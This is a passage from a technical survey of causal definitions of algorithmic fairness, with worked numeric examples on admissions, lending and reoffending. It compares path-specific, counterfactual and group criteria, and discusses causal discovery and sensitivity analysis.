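An average effect can also hide discrimination. In another of their examples, a company is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half of the applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. But direct discrimination lowered the chance of being hired by an average of 3.6 points for the women who applied, more than half of whom were young. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore recommend calculating the effects for narrower groups.

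### Business necessity and the two ideal worlds

Dividing a gap into parts does not show which parts are unfair. To judge that, Plečko and Bareinboim turn to American employment law. They compare disparate treatment (decisions that depend on race or sex) to the direct effect, and disparate impact (neutral rules with unequal results) to the indirect and spurious effects. Under disparate impact, an employer may defend a rule as a business necessity, which in causal terms means that certain paths are permitted. The path through the high school diploma at Duke Power was not permitted, because the diploma had little to do with job performance.

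*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) criticizes definitions that count every indirect effect as discrimination, because they leave no room for business necessity. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which a majority of the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that disputed promotion exams were not a business necessity. According to the paper, path-specific criteria only partly solve this problem.

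The university with the 20-point gap could get four different answers:

| Permitted reasons for a gap | Gap that counts as unfair |
|---|---|
| Test scores and residence | 5 points |
| Test scores only | 8 points |
| Residence only | 17 points |
| None | 20 points |

The infra-marginal and intersectional ideal worlds both count the 5 direct points as unfair. The infra-marginal ideal world permits the path through measured merit, so the 12 points that come from test scores are legitimate, while the intersectional ideal world blocks that path. Neither includes a variable like residence, so someone who adopts either view still has to decide how to treat the remaining 3 points.

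Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) similarly argue in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* that two group criteria, demographic parity and predictive parity, are points on a spectrum, and that an analyst's position on it depends on what counts as a business necessity.

A permission can also be partial. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Weak necessity permits a difference that already exists in the outcome being predicted, but not any extra difference that a cut-off adds. Strong necessity permits both. In the opening case, weak necessity would permit only the 18-point difference in the groups' pass rates, while strong necessity would permit the whole 30-point gap in admissions. Someone who thinks merit should count could therefore still object to the 12 points that the cut-off adds.

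### The objection that these criteria make everyone's goals harder to reach

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that following these criteria usually leads to bad decisions. They simulate 100,000 college applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores, and preparation also affects test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. They treat the path from race to the score through opportunities alone as unfair, since it may reflect access to coaching or a culturally biased test, but permit the path that also runs through preparation.

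Nilforoshan and colleagues then consider decision-makers who all value both graduates and diversity but weigh them differently. They call a policy strongly Pareto dominated if some other feasible policy is better by all of these decision-makers' standards. In the simulation, the best policy under each causal criterion was strongly Pareto dominated, because another policy produced more graduates and also admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. Under both counterfactual and path-specific fairness, the college had to admit students by a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance.

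The opening case, with 500 high scorers in group 1 and 200 in group 2, shows how the lottery arises. Suppose poor schools explain the whole difference. All of group 2's high scorers would then also have scored high in group 1, and so would 300 of its 800 low scorers, or 37.5 per cent. All of group 1's low scorers would have scored low in group 2 too. The university cannot tell which of group 2's low scorers are the 300, so it has to give all of them the same chance. Write H₁ and L₁ for the chances of admission of high and low scorers in group 1, and H₂ and L₂ for those in group 2. Counterfactual fairness requires

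H₂ = H₁

L₁ = L₂

L₂ = 0.375 H₁ + 0.625 L₁

Substituting the second equation into the third gives L₂ = H₁, so all four chances are equal. With 700 places, everyone has a 35 per cent chance, and the university admits 350 people from each group. Since 50 per cent of group 1 and 32 per cent of group 2 would pass the first year, it can expect 287 of the 700 to pass. It could instead admit 349 high scorers from group 1, and all 200 high scorers and 151 low scorers from group 2. It would then have more students from group 2 (351) and more expected passes (469).

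Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a change of group could turn any record into any other, a decision that satisfies the criterion can depend only on variables that the unfair paths do not affect. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age were unrelated to race, it could admit people by age but not by test score.

They reach a similar conclusion about causal versions of equalized odds. One of these requires admission rates to be equal across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The best policies for these decision-makers set one threshold per group. With two groups, the number of places and the equal rates among applicants who would graduate determine both thresholds, so the rates among the other applicants will be equal only by coincidence. The proof shows that, for almost every possible distribution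 of applicants, a policy that meets the criterion is dominated.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would therefore use causal reasoning to predict the results of a policy and include the value of diversity in the objective, as in the formula with λ. They concede that it is hard to estimate those results and to find out what people value.

### Replies to the objection

The lottery result has exceptions, which Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge. If race lowers everyone's score by the same amount, thresholds that differ by that amount satisfy the criterion. The employer's pass marks of 8.5 and 10.5 are an example, and so is Kusner and colleagues' second law school model, which assumes constant effects. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such cases are rare, and they are probably right, because people in the same group go to different schools and face different amounts of prejudice.

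The lottery result does not apply to path-specific criteria that require equality only on average over a broad group of people. In the opening case, the university could admit 350 high scorers from group 1, plus all 200 high scorers and 150 low scorers from group 2. Each group's admission rate would then be the same on average if its members had belonged to the other group, and the university could expect 470 passes. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that such policies are typically still dominated, but their proof covers criteria that must hold separately within at least two groups of similar people.

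A defender of the lottery can also point out that a dominated policy, though worse for every decision-maker in the class, may be better for some applicants. The 300 low scorers in group 2 who would have scored high with better schools have a 35 per cent chance of admission in the lottery and only 19 per cent under the alternative (151 of 800). Someone who thinks the university owes these 300 people something has a reason to reject the alternative. But this defence is weak because the lottery gives the same chance to the other 500 low scorers and turns away most of the high scorers in both groups.

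The 2025 paper *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* argues that the conflict between fairness and accuracy depends on the data used to measure accuracy. If the recorded outcomes are biased, a model that reproduces the bias will seem accurate. In an experiment that illustrates this, Chiappa and Gillam added direct discrimination against women to the Berkeley data. A model that used both sex and department matched 71.6 per cent of the decisions, and one that used only department matched 67.9 per cent. Their own method, which removes the direct effect of sex, matched 67.1 per cent. Most of the accuracy it lost was agreement with discriminatory decisions. The paper proposes adjusting the data towards the ideal world before training a model, so that fairness and accuracy no longer conflict.

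This answers the objection if the outcomes themselves are biased, for example if examiners mark group 2's students unfairly, but not if poor schools have left those students less prepared.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues for separating admissible paths from inadmissible ones, so that a model keeps the information from the admissible ones. Nabi and Shpitser's COMPAS results give this some support, since limiting the direct effect of race reduced accuracy less than dropping race altogether. But Nilforoshan and colleagues permitted the path through preparation in their simulation, and the simulated college still had to hold a lottery. It saw only the test score, which mixes preparation with coaching and cultural bias, so it could not use preparation alone.

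Better information could solve that problem. In the simulation, graduation depends on preparation, not on the test score. If the college could measure preparation separately, for example with coursework that coaching doesn't improve, it could admit the best-prepared applicants. This policy would satisfy path-specific fairness, because the unfair path doesn't affect preparation, and it would also produce the most graduates. Someone who thinks unequal schooling makes the path through preparation unfair as well would still object.

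## Theorems that lead from a causal graph to a group criterion

Criteria defined on causal paths depend on things nobody can observe, such as the test score an applicant would have had as a member of another group. Group criteria need only a table of decisions and outcomes. Researchers have therefore looked for theorems that let an analyst work out from a causal graph which group criterion a fair rule should satisfy.

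### Fair and unfair paths

The simplest result is Chiappa and Isaac's rule, which picks demographic parity when every path from the protected attribute to the outcome is unfair, and equalized odds or calibration when every path is fair. They illustrate it with a graph of college admissions:

gender → department → admission

gender → admission

qualifications → admission

Suppose a college with this graph admitted 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Ten points of the gap arose because women applied to more competitive departments, and ten because the committee was prejudiced. The college trains a model that predicts the committee's decisions perfectly. The model makes no errors about men or women, so it satisfies equalized odds. The committee admitted everyone the model marks for admission and nobody else, so the model also satisfies calibration. But it reproduces the full ten-point gap caused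 by prejudice. Both criteria compare the model's predictions with the recorded outcome, so neither can detect unfairness in that outcome.

If the college considers both paths unfair, the model should reproduce none of the 20-point gap, which is what demographic parity requires. If the committee had been even-handed and the college accepted department choice as a fair reason, a 10-point gap would be legitimate. The college would then only need to check that the model's mistakes don't depend on gender, for example with equalized odds or calibration. In the mixed case, where only the prejudice is unfair, the fair gap is 10 points. Demographic parity removes too much of the gap, and equalized odds and calibration allow too much of it, so the college needs a path-specific criterion. Chiappa and Isaac note that the path through department becomes unfair if the college lowers admission rates in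 the departments that women choose.

When every path is permitted, the rule allows either equalized odds or calibration, which conflict whenever base rates differ. Plečko and Bareinboim choose between them by comparing the prediction with the outcome along each path. The protected attribute must have no effect on the prediction along a forbidden path, and must have the same effect on the prediction as on the outcome along a permitted one. If every path is permitted, the most accurate prediction meets this standard and is calibrated.

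They tested the COMPAS scores this way on the Florida data. The table shows how many percentage points each path adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants.

| Path | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 |
| Through criminal record and current charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Through age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 |

If a court permitted only the path through age and sex, the predictions would fail on the other two paths. They would fail on the direct path even if the court permitted it, because there is no direct effect in recorded reoffending for them to match. But this standard judges predictions against recorded reoffending, so predictions that met it would still reflect the effects of heavier policing that Chiappa and Isaac describe.

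### Graphs on which equalized odds misleads

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, argue that equalized odds is usually the wrong choice even when nobody disputes the outcome. Their main example is a loan:

race → credit rating → repayment

interest rate → repayment

race → hair colour

Equalized odds correctly rules out predicting repayment from hair colour, which is only a proxy for race. It also rules out predicting repayment from credit rating or from the interest rate, although the interest rate has nothing to do with race in this graph.

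Some invented numbers show why. A bank makes 200 loans to each of two groups, half at a low rate and half at a high rate. In group 1, 80 per cent of borrowers have good credit ratings, and in group 2, 20 per cent do. Borrowers with good ratings repay 90 per cent of low-rate loans and 70 per cent of high-rate loans, while those with poor ratings repay 50 and 20 per cent. The bank predicts that every low-rate loan will be repaid and that no high-rate loan will. In group 1, 142 borrowers repay, and 82 of them (58 per cent) had the low rate. In group 2, 88 repay, and 58 of them (66 per cent) had it. The bank therefore correctly identifies a larger share of the repayers in group 2, which violates equalized odds. Equalized odds holds repayment fixed. Because repayment is a common effect of credit rating and interest rate, this creates an association between the rate and race.

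Baer and colleagues work out the best linear prediction from credit rating that satisfies equalized odds. It corrects each rating by the borrower's race and then adds random noise to the predictions for some groups. The university's lottery met equalized odds in a similar way, by admitting some low scorers from group 2 and turning away high scorers from group 1.

The difficulty arises because chance affects every outcome, so two borrowers with the same 80 per cent chance of repaying may end up in different columns of the table. Baer and colleagues therefore propose parity by signal, which requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true probability of the outcome. They regard the threshold test for police searches as one test of this kind. The standard is close to the infra-marginal view and has the same practical problem, since nobody knows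 the true probabilities.

Equalized odds does work when the outcome causes the records. In another example from Baer and colleagues, an advertiser wants to reach programmers. Gender affects who becomes a programmer, and programmers of either gender are equally likely to visit a certain programming website. Targeting people who visit the site then satisfies equalized odds. They think such graphs are rare, because people usually predict from things that happened earlier. Medicine is an important exception, since a disease causes the symptoms and test results from which doctors diagnose it.

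In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine more systematically which criteria the most accurate prediction is guaranteed to satisfy, depending on how the groups differ and whether the model is given a person's group.

| How the groups differ | Model without group | Model with group |
|---|---|---|
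| Different records, but the same record means the same risk | Calibration | Calibration |
| The same record means a different risk | Neither | Calibration |
| The outcome causes the record, and only its frequency differs | Equalized odds | Calibration |
| The outcome causes the record, but shows up differently in each group | Neither | Calibration |

The opening case belongs in the top row, because 80 per cent of high scorers in each group would pass. Only one of the eight combinations guarantees equalized odds, so unequal error rates are weak evidence that a model serves one group badly, and Pfohl and colleagues warn against reading them that way. They assume that accurate prediction is in everyone's interest and that the data represent the population. If inclusion in the data depends on both the outcome and either group or the record, a model can be calibrated in the data but not in the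 population.

### Three faults in the data and three criteria

Selection of this kind is one of the faults that Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, use to link graphs to criteria. They divide a person's record into a part that the protected attribute does not affect, written Z here, and a part that has no connection with the outcome except through the protected attribute. A counterfactually fair rule can use only Z. They then consider three graphs in which group and outcome are associated in the data although neither affects the other:

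Measurement error: Z → true outcome → recorded outcome ← group

Selection on the label: Z → outcome → inclusion in the data ← group

Selection on predictors: outcome ← Z → inclusion in the data ← group

In the graph for selection on the label, the arrow between Z and the outcome can point either way. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug to patients whose lab test is positive, and the data cover only people who had the test. Ill people are more likely to have it, and so are richer people. Group and illness are unrelated in the population, and group does not affect the test result Z. Bayes' theorem gives the distribution of Z among the people in the data:

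P(Z | Y, A, included) = P(included | Z, Y, A) × P(Z | Y, A) / P(included | Y, A)

Inclusion depends only on illness Y and group A, so P(included | Z, Y, A) equals P(included | Y, A). These two terms cancel in Bayes' rule for P(Z | Y, A, included), leaving P(Z | Y, A). Group affects neither illness nor the test result Z in the population, so P(Z | Y, A) equals P(Z | Y). People with the same illness status therefore have the same distribution of test results in both groups, even in the selected data, and any decision based on Z alone satisfies equalized odds.

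Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in each group are ill, and the test is positive for 80 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy ones. The data include 400 ill and 400 healthy people from group 1, but 200 ill and 50 healthy people from group 2.

| In the data | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people with a positive test | 320 of 400 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Healthy people with a positive test | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
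| All people with a positive test | 400 of 800 (50%) | 170 of 250 (68%) |
| Share of positive tests that are correct | 320 of 400 (80%) | 160 of 170 (94%) |

Equalized odds holds, while demographic parity and calibration fail. An auditor who required demographic parity or calibration would be asking doctors to treat some patients differently because of their group.

With measurement error, the criterion is demographic parity. Anthis and Veitch give the example of predicting reoffending when race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether people commit one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in each group reoffend, and the police record 100 of them in group 1 and all 200 in group 2. The recorded outcome is a collider between Z and group, so Z is independent of group as long as we don't condition on that outcome. A prediction based on Z therefore marks the same share of each group as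 risky. Equalized odds would condition on the recorded outcome and create an association between Z and group.

Selection on predictors leads to calibration. Suppose a bank has data only on its own customers, and both group and financial record affect who banks there. Financial records then differ between the two groups of customers, so demographic parity fails. But customers with the same record repay equally often in both groups, so calibration holds.

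Anthis and Veitch state this last result for both scores and yes-or-no decisions, but it is false for decisions. Suppose 40 per cent of customers with weak records repay, 60 per cent of those with fair records, and 90 per cent of those with strong ones. The bank lends to everyone with a fair or strong record and to no one else, and each group has 200 such customers. In group 1, 100 have fair records and 100 have strong ones, so 150 repay (75 per cent). In group 2, the wealthier members prefer another bank, which leaves 150 with fair records and 50 with strong ones, so 135 repay (67.5 per cent). The rule is counterfactually fair because a change of group would not alter anyone's record, yet the decisions are not calibrated. The proof assumes that fixing the decision also fixes the whole record, but a cut-off gives fair and strong records the same decision, which is the infra-marginal problem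 again. The result does hold for a score that keeps the repayment rate for each kind of record.

### Accuracy on unbiased data

Anthis and Veitch also prove that, under either kind of selection, the best counterfactually fair prediction is the most accurate one in the unselected population. For selection on the label, the result also requires the outcome to be as common in the data as in the population. In these cases, counterfactual fairness does not reduce accuracy measured on unbiased data.

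They tested this on the Adult census data, with a protected attribute that they assigned to half of the people. They created each fault artificially, trained models on the faulty data, and measured how often the models were right on the original data.

| Fault in the training data | Model using everything | Model without the protected attribute | Counterfactually fair model | Model trained on the original data |
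|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

The gains over the model that uses everything are 1.7 points, 1.0 point and zero. Under selection on the label, leaving out the protected attribute gives almost all the benefit. Under measurement error, the fair model still falls almost 5 points short of a model trained on correct data, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that case.

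The fairness results follow the theory more closely. Under each fault, the fair model came within half a percentage point of satisfying the criterion that the theorem assigns to that fault, and it missed the others by between 8 and 82 points. These experiments show that the theorem identifies the right criterion when the graph is correct, but not how often real data have one of these graphs, because the researchers created the faults themselves.

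### The cases the theorem leaves out

All three graphs assume what Anthis and Veitch call a "purely spurious" association, meaning that once a person's group and Z are known, the rest of their record gives no further information about the outcome. This rules out any variable through which the protected attribute affects the outcome.

The test score in the opening case is such a variable if group 2's schools offered no advanced courses. Poor schooling lowered the scores, and the lower scores reflect a real difference in who would pass the first year. The theorem therefore does not cover the intersectional graph, in which disadvantage changes people's actual abilities, or the infra-marginal graph, which has the same arrow from group to merit. It covers cases in which the two views would largely agree because the gap in outcomes comes from bad records or a bad sample.

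The reoffending example depends on the same assumption. If discrimination has made one group poorer and poverty leads to crime, race affects offending as well as the police records, and the association is no longer purely spurious. Anthis and Veitch list this restriction among the limits of their work.

Real data can also have more than one fault. Everyone in a dataset on reoffending has been arrested. If the police arrest members of one group for minor behaviour that they ignore in others, that group's defendants have less serious records on average, which is selection on predictors. If the police also record that group's later crimes more often, there is measurement error too. With both faults present, none of the three criteria identifies the fair rule. A counterfactually fair prediction violates demographic parity because the defendants in the two groups differ, calibration because people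 with the same record have different recorded outcomes in the two groups, and equalized odds because holding the recorded outcome fixed creates a further association.

### Whether counterfactual fairness is demographic parity

Anthis and Veitch connect counterfactual fairness to different group criteria depending on the causal graph. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, make the stronger claim that it amounts to demographic parity in general.

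One half of the result is that every counterfactually fair rule satisfies demographic parity. Such a rule depends only on a person's hidden characteristics, which are independent of their group, so its decisions are independent of group too. Bhadane and colleagues prove the same for the Berkeley admissions, assuming there are no hidden common causes. Under that assumption, the 9-point gap between men's and women's admission rates shows that the admissions were not counterfactually fair. This holds even if every committee was impartial, because counterfactual fairness also counts the effect of gender through department choice.

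Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts this half only for the simplest graphs. Silva, who helped propose counterfactual fairness, points out that the definition allows a rule to use variables that are associated with the protected attribute but not affected by it. In the earlier university example, 70 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 lived in the state. A university that admitted every resident and nobody else would admit the two groups at these rates, but it would be counterfactually fair because changing an applicant's group would not change where they live.

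Conversely, "trivial" changes make any rule that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter define the hidden characteristic as the rule's own output. By definition, this characteristic doesn't change with the person's group, and under parity it is independent of group, so a decision based on it is counterfactually fair.

The hotel chain that showed a promotion to wealthy white people and less affluent black people satisfied demographic parity. By this argument, it was also counterfactually fair, with "someone who gets the promotion" as the hidden characteristic. But a wealthy black customer would have seen the promotion if they had been white. Silva argues that the proof treats a mathematical construction as if it were a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they choose the causal model themselves, and they acknowledge Nilforoshan and colleagues' proof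 that a rule with demographic parity can fail counterfactual fairness once somebody else has fixed the model. Their theorem is therefore correct but of little use, because choosing a model to make a rule fair provides no evidence that the rule is fair.

Silva shows that demographic parity reveals little about how a person would have been treated as a member of the other group, even when the protected attribute has no hidden common cause with anything else. His example converts each person's score into a position within their own group. On the test where one group averages 10 and the other 12, each with a standard deviation of 1, an employer sets pass marks of 10.5 and 12.5, so 31 per cent of each group pass. An applicant from the lower-scoring group scores 11 and gets the job. Whether the same person would have got it as a member of the other group depends on how strongly a person's two possible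 scores are correlated.

| Correlation between a person's scores in the two groups | Chance that this applicant would have passed in the other group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 31% |

The employer's records are identical in all three rows, and no experiment could distinguish the rows, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. Demographic parity gives counterfactual fairness only in the top row, which assumes that unfair conditions lower everyone's score by the same number of points.

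Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used. A simple method that moves each student from their relative position within their own group to the same position in the whole population had a prediction error of about 0.92, compared with 0.94 for the model that infers a student's knowledge. The model that uses only the part of each score that race and sex do not predict had a lower error, 0.91, but clearly failed demographic parity. Silva replies that this failure reflects a badly specified causal model, not a fault in the definition.

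The simple method keeps applicants in the same order within each group, which Rosenblatt and Witter regard as a mark of trustworthiness. This is attractive if everyone in a group faces the same obstacles. But an applicant who scored 9 after losing three points to unfair conditions would still rank behind one who scored 9.5 after losing half a point, although under fair conditions they would have scored 12 and 10.

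The dispute also affects Anthis and Veitch, whose paper Silva names as one to check for missing assumptions. Their equivalences state that counterfactual fairness implies the group criterion and that the group criterion implies counterfactual fairness. The second implication depends on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects never cancel out exactly. This is reasonable for effects that arise on their own. Baer and colleagues note that exact cancellation is unusual unless someone constructs it, but a developer who trains a model with a penalty for breaking parity is constructing it. Anthis and Veitch nevertheless suggest using such tools to enforce counterfactual fairness. The resulting model may balance one group's gains and losses on average, while many individuals would have received a different decision if they had belonged to the other group.

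*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still relies on the claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent when it rejects counterfactual fairness as a standard for monitoring models. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a connection between the two criteria for a narrower purpose, to adapt methods that adjust a trained model to satisfy demographic parity.

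Suppose the graph is right, group shares no common cause with the variables the rule uses, and the data represent the whole population, unlike those in the lab-test and bank examples. A rule that fails demographic parity is then not counterfactually fair. If the rule passes, an auditor still needs to know what would have happened to the same people in the other group to tell whether it is counterfactually fair.

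## What evidence can show about the causal graph

Theorems of this kind start from a causal graph, so someone has to supply one. Records of group, measured merit and outcome cannot do it alone, because anyone can break the same table down in more than one way:

P(A, X, Y) = P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Y | A, X)

P(A, X, Y) = P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(X | A, Y)

In any dataset, the joint distribution of merit and outcome can be factored to fit a graph in which merit affects the outcome or one in which the outcome affects merit, so the distribution alone cannot show which graph is correct. Dates can sometimes show which came first, since an autumn exam cannot affect a score from the previous spring. But dates are not enough to determine whether a hidden cause lies behind both, or whether group affects merit through free choices or through poor schools.

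### Two graphs behind the same loan records

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe two situations that produce identical data but seem to call for different moral judgements. With loans, the graphs look like this:

Situation 1: group → repayment → financial record, and group → language spoken at home

Situation 2: group → wealth → repayment

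In situation 1, repayment stands for a borrower's reliability, which shows in the financial record. Invented numbers show how the two can match. Each group has 800 people, of whom 600 in group 1 and 200 in group 2 would repay a loan. In both groups, three-quarters of those who would repay have a good record, as do a quarter of those who would default. Group 1 then has 500 people with good records, of whom 450 would repay, and 300 with poor records, of whom 150 would. Group 2 has 300 people with good records, of whom 150 would repay, and 500 with poor records, of whom 50 would. A bank that wants the most accurate score will therefore use home language as well as the record, because language reveals the group.

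In situation 2, repayment depends only on wealth, so the most accurate score uses wealth alone. Ninety per cent of wealthy people would repay, as would 50 per cent of people with middling wealth and 10 per cent of poor people. Group 1 has 500 wealthy people and 300 with middling wealth, and group 2 has 300 with middling wealth and 500 poor people. The bank's table is the same in both situations.

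| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 450 of 500 would repay | nobody |
| 50 | 150 of 300 would repay | 150 of 300 would repay |
| 10 | nobody | 50 of 500 would repay |

Suppose the bank lends to everyone who scores at least 50. In situation 1, it lends to people with poor records if they speak group 1's language but refuses people with the same records if they speak group 2's. In situation 2, it lends to everyone with at least middling wealth, regardless of group. Any test that uses only group, score, decision and repayment gives the same result in both situations.

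The remedy also has a different meaning in each situation. The bank could satisfy equalized odds by lending only to the 500 top scorers in group 1 and the 300 people in group 2 who score 50. It would then approve 75 per cent of those who would repay in each group (450 of 600 and 150 of 200) and 25 per cent of those who would default (50 of 200 and 150 of 600). In situation 1, this means lending to everyone with a good record and ignoring language. In situation 2, it means lending to applicants of middling wealth in group 2 while refusing those in group 1, who are just as likely to repay.

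Hardt and colleagues use an example with continuous scores in which 88 per cent of one group and 12 per cent of the other have the good outcome. They prove that group, outcome, the most accurate score and the best equalized-odds score have the same joint distribution under both causal graphs. A file that also listed everyone's language, record and wealth could still have come from either graph, because the wealth variable in their construction equals the sum of the language and record variables.

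Kilbertus and colleagues build their theorem about unresolved discrimination on this pair. Suppose everyone agrees that wealth is a fair reason to refuse a loan and that home language is not. The bank's first rule then shows unresolved discrimination in situation 1 but not in situation 2. A criterion based only on the data must give the same result in both, so it must be wrong in one of them. The people applying it agree on the moral question but are missing a fact about causes.

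The match depends on a coincidence. In situation 1, group affects repayment directly, yet among people with the same score, knowing their group doesn't help predict repayment. This requires an exact cancellation, which faithfulness rules out. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellations happen naturally when someone designs a predictor. If the loan score already uses all the information group provides about repayment, group adds nothing to the prediction. The theorem is therefore most damaging for audits that have only scores and outcomes, since an analyst with the raw variables has more evidence.

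### What causal discovery recovers

Causal discovery algorithms look for graphs that fit the patterns of independence in data. They can often identify a collider, because its causes are unrelated until one holds it fixed. For example, test scores and musical talent may be unrelated among all applicants to a school but correlated among those admitted. A chain and a common cause produce the same pattern of independence, so the algorithms usually return several possible graphs. They also require plenty of data, the assumption of faithfulness and, in many cases, the assumption that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones.

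Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three well-known causal discovery algorithms on the Adult census data, with income as the outcome. One found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, for example through marital status and working hours. Another also found the direct arrow from sex but no path from race to income. The third, which allows for hidden common causes, could fully orient only the path from marital status to income. An auditor who ran only the second could report that race does not affect income, but the algorithm showed only that it found no such path among the dataset's variables, which do not include discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education.

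That study had no correct graph to compare with. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, asked a medical expert to draw one for 299 heart-failure patients. Four algorithms recovered between 6 and 10 of its 27 links. The estimated direct effect of gender on death was −6.9 per cent with the expert's graph and +3.2 per cent with a discovered one, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign means little. It is more worrying that every variable but one moved from the indirect part of the gap to the spurious part, since many people would judge those two parts differently. The expert's graph is also an unreliable standard, because it came from one person and contains cycles.

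Language models can also propose causal graphs, because they have learned a lot about medicine and society. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026), the same team had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, build causal graphs from only the names and descriptions of variables in Alzheimer's disease. The reference graph has one path from sex to a cognitive test score, through brain volume. In 12 of 15 runs, the verdict on whether sex affected the score disagreed with the reference. The method with the most accurate graphs overall disagreed in all five of its runs, mostly because it left out the arrow from sex. Newer models may well do better, but with any model, a graph can have most of its arrows right and still lack the only one an auditor cares about.

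An auditor can also test a model without settling on a single causal graph. Valério et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, check a model under every graph consistent with the data and domain knowledge, assuming no hidden variables. If the verdict is the same under all of them, the auditor doesn't need to choose one. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) describes a related approach that weights each graph by how well it fits. Weighting helps when some graphs fit badly, but it can't settle the loan example, where the two graphs fit equally well and lead to opposite verdicts.

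### How far a verdict survives bad data

Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption, such as accurate records, would have to be to change the conclusion. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, apply it to three faults. The recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters, some people may be missing from the data, or the decision-maker's other policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default. Among standard fairness datasets tied to a real decision, 69 per cent had the first fault, 85 per cent had the second and 85 per cent had the third. All had at least one, and about 60 per cent had all three.

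Small errors in the record of who reoffended can hide a large difference between groups in false negative rates. Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags 70 of the 100 people recorded as reoffending and 200 of the other 900, so its false negative rate appears to be 30 per cent in both. Now suppose the police missed 50 reoffenders in each group, or 5 per cent of its members. The actual false negative rate is 53 per cent if the tool flagged none of the 50, and 20 per cent if it flagged them all. The two groups' rates could therefore differ by as much as 33 points. Demographic parity is unaffected, because the tool flags 27 per cent of each group whoever reoffended.

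Fawkes and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on these datasets to satisfy various criteria. Demographic parity was the most robust. Equalized odds was less robust than a requirement on either error rate alone, because it fails if either rate differs between groups. Criteria like predictive parity were the most fragile when outcomes were mislabelled. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult data, the largest possible violation could occur with 5 per cent of labels wrong and 5 per cent of people missing. These are worst cases, and real errors rarely follow such a harmful pattern. Robustness to bad labels is no reason to think that demographic parity is the right criterion, because demographic parity ignores the outcome even when the labels are correct.

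A causal assumption can narrow the range of possible rates. Suppose everyone recorded as reoffending really did, and that, within each group, whether the police miss a reoffender does not depend on that person's file. The tool would then have flagged about 70 per cent of the missed reoffenders too, or 35 of the 50. That makes 105 of 150 in total, so the recorded rate is correct. Fawkes and colleagues prove that this holds however many reoffenders the police miss. The result depends on leaving one arrow out of the causal graph, from a person's file to the recording of a crime. But if police watch people with long records more closely, that arrow belongs in the graph. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise running the analysis with few assumptions first, to see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

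Hidden causes can similarly undermine counterfactual fairness. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) used the law school data to build a predictor that is fair if nothing hidden affects both college grades and LSAT scores. They then let a hidden cause link the two and measured how much the predictions would change if a student's race were different. Unfairness rose quickly at first, levelled off while the correlation due to the hidden cause went from about 0.1 to 0.9, and then rose again. It stayed below the unfairness they calculated for predictors that ignore the graph. This comparison slightly favours the fair predictor, because they scored the others by their distance from its predictions and not by how they would respond to a change of race. Data from a survey of British health service staff showed a similar pattern.

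The damage was limited because the errors in the estimated effects cancel out. Suppose belonging to a group lowers grades by 1 point and test scores by 1.5 points in total, and all the effects are linear. Because of a hidden cause, the analyst may estimate that each grade point adds 0.8 points to the test score when it really adds 0.5. The analyst will then estimate the direct effect of group as 0.7 points instead of 1. The total is still 1.5, so the correction is still right, but only if the gap between the groups in the data equals the effect of belonging to one of them.

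### When the data leave people out

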